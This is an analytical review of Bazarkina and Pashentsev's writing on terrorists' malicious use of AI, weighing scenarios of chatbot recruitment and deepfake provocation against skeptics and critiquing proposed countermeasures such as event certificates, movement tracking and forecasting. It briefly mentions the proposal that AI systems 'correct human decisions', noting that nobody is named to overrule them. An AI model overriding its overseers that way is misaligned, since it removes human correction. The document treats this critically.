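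The 2019 article warns that deepfakes could become so common that people stop believing any video or audio evidence. A forged confession would then be much less convincing, but so would a genuine denial. Byman and Subrahmanian think terrorists may not need people to believe the forgeries, since confusion or outrage can be enough for their purposes.

The premises make it likely that terrorists will use AI to deceive people and that some of these deceptions will do serious harm. They don't establish a "qualitatively new level", partly because Bazarkina and Pashentsev never define one. Sending ten times as many recruitment messages is the same activity on a larger scale, whereas a program that found, befriended and recruited people without a human recruiter would be a much better candidate for something qualitatively new.

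### From single-task AI to general-purpose models

In their 2019 article, Bazarkina and Pashentsev assumed that no such program existed. They wrote that the threats of the time all came from narrow AI, software that is good at a single task such as playing chess or predicting sales. The attackers they describe therefore need separate tools to analyze moods, chat and forge videos, as well as somebody who can make the tools work together. They cited a survey in which experts saw only a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans within nine years.

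General-purpose models remove much of this difficulty. The same model can analyze a person's posts, write to them in their own language and draft a public statement. This makes tools easier to combine and reduces the need for the skilled recruits whom the makers of *Kybernetiq* hoped to reach. The model can also converse with potential recruits, a step missing from Bazarkina's account of recruitment.

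In a 2022 experiment, the developer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on three years of posts from a 4chan politics board known for its racism, then let a bot add tens of thousands of new posts. According to Baele, the human users took a long time to realize that a bot was posting. A bot can therefore pass as a political ally among strangers, as the first scenario requires. But these users already held extreme views, so the experiment is not evidence that a bot can win over an outsider.

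Terrorists also have to get hold of a suitable model. The big companies build in safeguards against extremist content, and a group that uses a commercial service may leave evidence for the police. But there are many alternatives, and a group needs only one that works. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models available for download from the website Hugging Face on May 26, 2026, though many were variants of one another.

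In the later work *Регулирование рисков, связанных со злонамеренным использованием искусственного интеллекта* ("Regulation of risks associated with the malicious use of artificial intelligence"), Bazarkina, Pashentsev and Mikhalevich (2024) report Europol's view that large language models make manipulative messages quicker to produce and more credible. They also report its concern that supporters could build a "virtual caliphate" in a shared online world and recruit people there. Users of the game platform Roblox had already recreated Nazi gas chambers. A virtual caliphate might offer recruits a new experience, while language models improve an old method.

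### More efficient, or different in kind?

Glazzard and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion to Bazarkina's, though they don't discuss her work. They accept that generative AI is widely available to terrorists and makes propaganda and research faster and cheaper. Their main doubt is about its effect. People ignore most of what they see online and judge the rest by what they already believe and what those around them think. Everyone else can also produce more content now, so terrorists have to compete harder for the same attention. Glazzard and colleagues also find nothing in the research to show how chatbots could automate a process as messy and personal as radicalization.

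This objection applies strongly to one passage in the 2019 article. Drawing on the Russian writers Larina and Ovchinskiy, Bazarkina and Pashentsev imagine "synthetic information products" that would drive large numbers of people into depression and then prompt them to take particular actions. This assumes that a message works something like an injection, a theory of communication that Glazzard and colleagues describe as largely discredited. The objection applies less to Bazarkina's account of recruitment, because her recruiter looks for one person's particular need and responds to it in conversation.

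Glazzard and colleagues also see a drawback in scenarios themselves. Officials who prepare for an imagined catastrophe have less money and attention for other work, and a threat can start to seem plausible simply because people keep hearing about it. The researchers cite the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Similarly, an official who has read enough scenarios about forged claims might see a foreign plot in an ordinary hoax.

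Byman and Subrahmanian likewise expect the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Their brief isn't fully independent of the *CTC Sentinel* article, which it quotes on how speculative claims about AI and terrorism are. In *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Terrorism*, a review of 28 sources, Houser and Dong regard terrorists as willing innovators, but they too conclude that AI will probably augment what terrorists already do, including propaganda, recruitment and cyber operations. Their review is better evidence of what researchers expect than of what terrorists have achieved with AI.

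Some of the skeptics' evidence is also getting old. Glazzard and colleagues describe terrorists' efforts with generative AI as "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact", quoting a report from July 2024. They also cite an unpublished 2026 paper in which Thomas Hegghammer observes that jihadists don't appear to be using generative AI, and attributes this to a lack of operational need. His observation is hard to reconcile with the accounts of former members of Islamic State and Boko Haram, who in September 2026 described an organized network that used AI models.

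Bazarkina's best reply would be that a large enough gain in efficiency changes what a group can do. Terrorist groups don't need to persuade many people. If one person in 100,000 responds to an approach, a recruiter who can contact 1,000 people will almost certainly find nobody, while a program that contacts ten million will find about 100. If competition for attention cut the response rate to a tenth, ten recruits would remain, and ten people can do a great deal of harm. But some of those who responded would be police officers, and nobody knows the real response rate.

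There is some evidence that software can sustain the necessary relationship. ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion in the weeks before he was arrested with a loaded crossbow at Windsor Castle in 2021. No terrorist group was behind the chatbot, and it may only have encouraged a plan that Chail already had. Still, even the skeptics Byman and Subrahmanian think that radicalization through such companions may be AI's most significant social effect on terrorism.

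Her case is stronger for provocation than for recruitment. A forged claim of responsibility doesn't have to change anyone's beliefs permanently, because a few hours of anger may be enough to start a riot. Forecasts about communication also have a better record than forecasts about exotic weapons. Glazzard and colleagues themselves credit the researchers who paid early attention to livestreaming on social media, and say their work has held up much better than the warnings about cyberweapons.

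Baele argues that extremists gain new abilities from AI, the state responds with new powers and AI systems of its own, and the extremists adapt again, which leaves both strong states and extremists more powerful. He considers two other diagnoses incomplete because both treat AI as a revolution. In the alarming one, AI gives extremists cheap propaganda in any language and chatbots that run around the clock. In the reassuring one, laws, company safeguards and better detection contain the problem. Bazarkina and Pashentsev share the alarm but also expect AI to become an equally effective means of defense, so neither diagnosis fully matches their view.

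Baele's account is relevant to the scenarios because provocation aims to make a government overreact. A forgery that journalists exposed within a day could still succeed if the government had already adopted emergency powers and then kept them. But his evidence that this cycle has begun for AI is weak. One of his examples of a state response is a $2 billion American military research program from 2018, which predates most of the extremist uses he describes by several years.

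## What she recommends to states and international bodies

Bazarkina's most concrete advice is in the 2019 article she wrote with Pashentsev, which proposes preventive measures for each of its two attack scenarios and ends with some general ones. The 2024 monograph, which she wrote alone, mainly assesses how the EU's counter-terrorism bodies communicate, and most of its advice concerns institutions and training.

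### Checking events and watching movements

In the first scenario, a chatbot invites someone to a fake political event, where terrorists kidnap or kill them. To prevent this, Bazarkina and her co-author suggest that security services use AI to check whether an announced event's organizers, time, venue and number of participants are real. Events might then need a certificate, which anyone invited could look up. Technical specialists would protect the certificate databases.

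Certificates would help against invitations to fake events, but less against attackers who invite the victim to a real event and wait for them on the way, or who register their own meeting under a harmless name.

The certificates would also give the state a register of political gatherings and their organizers. An official who disliked an opposition meeting wouldn't have to ban it, because he could withhold the certificate and make the meeting look like a terrorist trap. If the register leaked, terrorists could use it to choose targets. A party or trade union could instead digitally sign its own announcements, so that people could check where an invitation came from without the state keeping a list. A signature wouldn't show that an unknown group is trustworthy, but people already have reason to be cautious about invitations from strangers.

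Bazarkina and her co-authors also suggest using AI to track people's movements in potentially dangerous areas, or unusual departures from their everyday routes. Because very few people plan attacks, most of the alarms could be false. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning attacks, and that a system catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would produce 99 correct alarms and 99,999 false ones, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter. If each check took an officer one day, about 450 officers would need a year to check everyone flagged. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

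Bazarkina and Pashentsev do set a limit on this monitoring. They write that it "should not be active" unless something threatens the people concerned, so that it doesn't infringe on democratic rights and personal freedoms. Perhaps they mean that the police should leave people alone until there is a sign of danger. That would spare many innocent people a police visit, but it doesn't meet the objection. A system can recognize an unusual route only if it already knows the usual one, so it has to record people's movements in advance. The system's alarm is also supposed to be the sign of danger. If the police ignore it, they miss the plotters, and if they follow it up, the limit protects nobody whom the system flags. Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't apply the limit to the event register.

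A narrower version of the system would be easier to defend. The article doesn't specify whose routes the system should follow, and in the scenario the person who departs from a routine may well be the victim. A politician who had received threats could agree to be tracked, as they might accept a bodyguard. The system would also raise fewer false alarms if it covered only a small area already under threat. Among 5,000 people with one plotter, the same error rate would give about 50 false alarms, which a police team could check.

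EU law now restricts the broader version. Since February 2025, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. EU law counts automated analysis of someone's movements as profiling, so a system that rated people as likely terrorists from their routes alone would probably be illegal. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service might be allowed to use a system that is banned for the police.

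Bazarkina's solo work contains another objection. In her 2019 conference paper on technology in EU counter-terrorism, she notes that the police may be accused of unjustified spying, which provocateurs from terrorist groups can use to portray the state as repressive. In the monograph, she criticizes the EU's 2005 counter-terrorism strategy for emphasizing restrictions, including controls on suspects' travel, and says such measures repeatedly caused anger about lost freedoms. Tracking ordinary people's daily routes would make it much easier for provocateurs to portray the state as repressive.

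### Forecasting unrest

To counter killings timed to coincide with predicted unrest, as in the second scenario, the authors want states and supranational bodies to use predictive analytics themselves and respond to the forecasts with social, economic and political measures that bring long-term stability. They think it is particularly important to predict political and inter-religious conflicts. They also recommend long-term policies that bring people of different religions and sects together in projects useful to society, which wouldn't necessarily need AI.

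Forecasts about whole societies avoid some of the problems of predicting individuals. Two UN bodies, UNICRI and UNCCT, drew the same distinction in *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a guide for police and counter-terrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia. They judged that algorithms predicting individual behavior were likely to remain "of very limited value", and warned of discrimination and mass surveillance. They saw more use in anonymized data that revealed trends or helped agencies decide where to put scarce resources.

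One of Bazarkina and Pashentsev's examples is a 2013 study of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Researchers used data on the group's ideology and history to work out which conditions might reduce its attacks, and turned the results into policy recommendations. This is close to what Bazarkina and Pashentsev want, although it covers one organization rather than a whole society.

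The UN guide is older than today's general-purpose models, which may be better at predicting what individuals will do. But plotters are still rare, so false alarms remain a problem.

The forecasting program that Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe, EMBERS, is poorly suited to their purpose. It predicted the date, place and protesting population of unrest up to 30 days ahead. That is enough time for a government to ban a march or send in the police, but not to repair an economy or reconcile two religious communities. Slower indicators, such as unemployment or surveys of trust between communities, would be more useful for the policies Bazarkina and Pashentsev have in mind. The shared projects are probably the safest part of this advice, because they could do some good even if the forecast were wrong.

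### Answering propaganda

For countries and regions in economic and social trouble, the joint article recommends that governments explain terrorists' economic and political goals and ideology, and improve living conditions. It predicts that AI will help anti-terrorist content outnumber terrorist content. It also recommends using AI to make this content more attractive and sometimes even shocking, for example by showing the results of attacks in vivid sound and color, but never to serve corrupt elites.

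The advice to explain is sounder than the advice to shock. Vivid pictures of victims may turn some people against a terrorist group, but they can also spread the fear the group wanted to cause. If a government used AI to alter the pictures and journalists found out, people might stop believing its genuine evidence too.

The OSCE's *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes DebunkBot, a chatbot built by American researchers that lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In a follow-up study, a purely factual approach worked better than one that was persuasive but presented no factual evidence. These results favor explanation, but only tentatively, because conspiracy theories aren't the same as terrorist propaganda.

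The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia and the United States, published this policy brief in December 2025 for people who work to prevent violent extremism. Its Secretariat wrote the brief without seeking agreement from the participating states. The Secretariat's general advice is much more cautious than Bazarkina and Pashentsev's. It says practitioners shouldn't use generative AI in prevention work until they can reduce its risks to an acceptable level. It considers translation and summaries fairly low-risk as long as people check the results, but sees much greater risk in chatbots that try to draw people away from extremism, partly because biased data could lead the chatbots to flag too many members of a minority.

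The OSCE brief leaves out police uses of AI such as predictive analytics, and the joint 2019 article predates tools like ChatGPT. Both cover counter-messages, but only the brief raises the concern that a chatbot labeled as AI may not seem authentic, when research suggests that prevention messages need a credible messenger, such as a victim of terrorism or a former extremist.

Bazarkina's monograph gives a good example of such a messenger, the former extremist who created *Abdullah-X*. This cartoon series follows a young Muslim in London who struggles to leave extremist beliefs behind, and it relies more on rational argument than on plot. AI could copy the drawing style, but it couldn't give the series a creator who had been an extremist. Bazarkina doesn't report whether the series changed viewers' minds.

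In the same book, she argues that removing content isn't enough because propagandists can immediately repost it on mirror sites and new social media profiles. A group organized like a state, as Islamic State was, can do this especially well. Removal is still the EU's most common response. In a two-day operation in March 2018, Europol and police from five countries found more than 900 pieces of terrorist propaganda on blog and video services and referred them to moderators. Since June 2022, platforms have had one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, and those that persistently fail to comply risk fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover.

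Fast removal probably still has some value, because a video that disappears within an hour may reach fewer people even if copies survive. Bazarkina doesn't call for an end to removal, but she agrees with Reed, Ingram and Whittaker's 2017 study for the European Parliament that many people may consider it a crude tool, since the line between extremist content and political opinion can be thin.

Bazarkina doesn't think counter-propaganda is enough either. She says it has to suit its audience and take account of the public interest, but people also need to be able to resist manipulation themselves. She thinks this is particularly true of security staff, and wants agencies to train them for the communication threats that come with terrorism. This seems sensible, since an officer who sees a forged claim of responsibility an hour after a bombing is under the same pressure as everyone else and may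 have to act on the claim.

The EU projects she describes mostly prepare officers to help others. CoPPRa, which began in 2009, produced manuals and online courses to help police prevent radicalization. In a Dutch project from 2020, officers talk to young people in online games. These projects don't show whether an officer can spot a forgery under stress. An agency could test this by including an unannounced forgery in an exercise.

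### Lessons from the EU's agencies

Bazarkina examines four EU bodies in detail. The first is the Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, a post the EU created after the Madrid bombings of March 2004. Gijs de Vries, who held it first, had little funding and couldn't propose laws or set the agenda for ministers' meetings. He found that only ten of 25 government representatives took his role seriously.

His successor, Gilles de Kerchove, paid more attention to communication, but mainly proposed blocking content and reintegrating people already involved in extremism. Bazarkina thinks his public appeals were too unemotional to compete with propaganda that promised quick solutions. She also suggests that his criticism of Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance, may have damaged his image among people who associate Snowden with civil liberties. She cites no polling for either judgment. Despite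 these criticisms, she considers the Coordinator's communication role promising and wants the EU to develop it.

Eurojust, the agency that coordinates prosecutors and judges, communicates mostly within its network of experts. Europol does more to reach the public and advises writers who want to include it in their stories. It also became much more useful to national police forces after the 2015 Paris attacks. Between 2016 and 2018, entries in its information systems rose from 6,000 to half a million. This is good evidence that governments shared more information, though it doesn't show how many attacks the sharing prevented.

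INTCEN, the EU's Intelligence and Situation Centre, is the most closed of the four and has no website. It depends on what national intelligence services send it. Critics have complained about its lack of transparency, but Bazarkina replies that the secrecy follows from its sources and purpose.

Bazarkina credits the EU with bringing national security services into a common system and building useful networks of experts. But the Coordinator and the agencies depend on national governments, which choose what intelligence to pass on. She blames this dependence for poor coordination and for some agencies' failure to explain their work to the public. She also thinks the EU prioritized preventing radicalization too late. It began developing an alternative to terrorists' worldview in response to attacks, but the rules of crisis communication call for prevention long before a crisis.

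The point about voluntary sharing applies better to intelligence than to court cases. Bazarkina reports that since October 2023 national authorities have had to tell Eurojust about every terrorism investigation once it reaches a judicial authority, even if it involves no other country. Governments can evidently accept a duty to share when the law clearly defines what they must share.

### Technology companies and research centers

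In her 2019 conference paper, Bazarkina concludes that outsourcing counter-terrorism technology to companies can run into obstacles if their interests conflict with the authorities'. She presents this as a problem for further research.

Her monograph describes SIRIUS, a Europol and Eurojust project that helps investigators obtain electronic evidence from online services but still depends heavily on the companies' goodwill. At least three terrorism investigations needed such evidence in 2020. Several platforms handed over basic information about users, while police were still trying to obtain the contents of the suspects' profiles through the courts. Bazarkina expects new EU rules to make companies' help compulsory sooner. That would solve the authorities' problem, but a company that insists on a court order may be protecting its users as well as its business.

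The joint article also calls for national and international centers where technical specialists and experts in the humanities and social sciences would simulate malicious uses of AI and work out defenses. It recommends informing security agencies, politicians, activists and ideally the whole public about these threats, because sensational news stories make them harder to understand.

The OSCE makes some similar recommendations, including more money for independent research and closer cooperation between governments, companies and civil society. It also wants small pilot projects and standard tests, for example of whether a model can distinguish non-violent extremism from incitement to terrorism. Bazarkina and Pashentsev would benefit from adding such tests, since they want analytical systems that warn of threats and, "if necessary, correct human decisions for the benefit of humans". They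 don't say who could overrule the system if it were wrong.

Bazarkina found that EU governments hold back intelligence from one another even though they are allies, so Russia and Western states are unlikely to share much of it through international centers. A center could more realistically exchange published research, examples of deepfakes and methods for detecting them.

No government or international body is known to have adopted these proposals. Similar projects are weak evidence of influence, because some of the ideas were already circulating. The EU's RED-Alert project, which used AI to find terrorist content and early signs of radicalization online, began in 2017, two years before the joint article appeared. Police who tested it told its developers that it was a significant improvement on their existing tools, but as of 2021 nobody had used it outside tests, according to UNICRI and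 UNCCT. The event certificate is a more distinctive proposal, so a state introducing one would be better evidence of influence.
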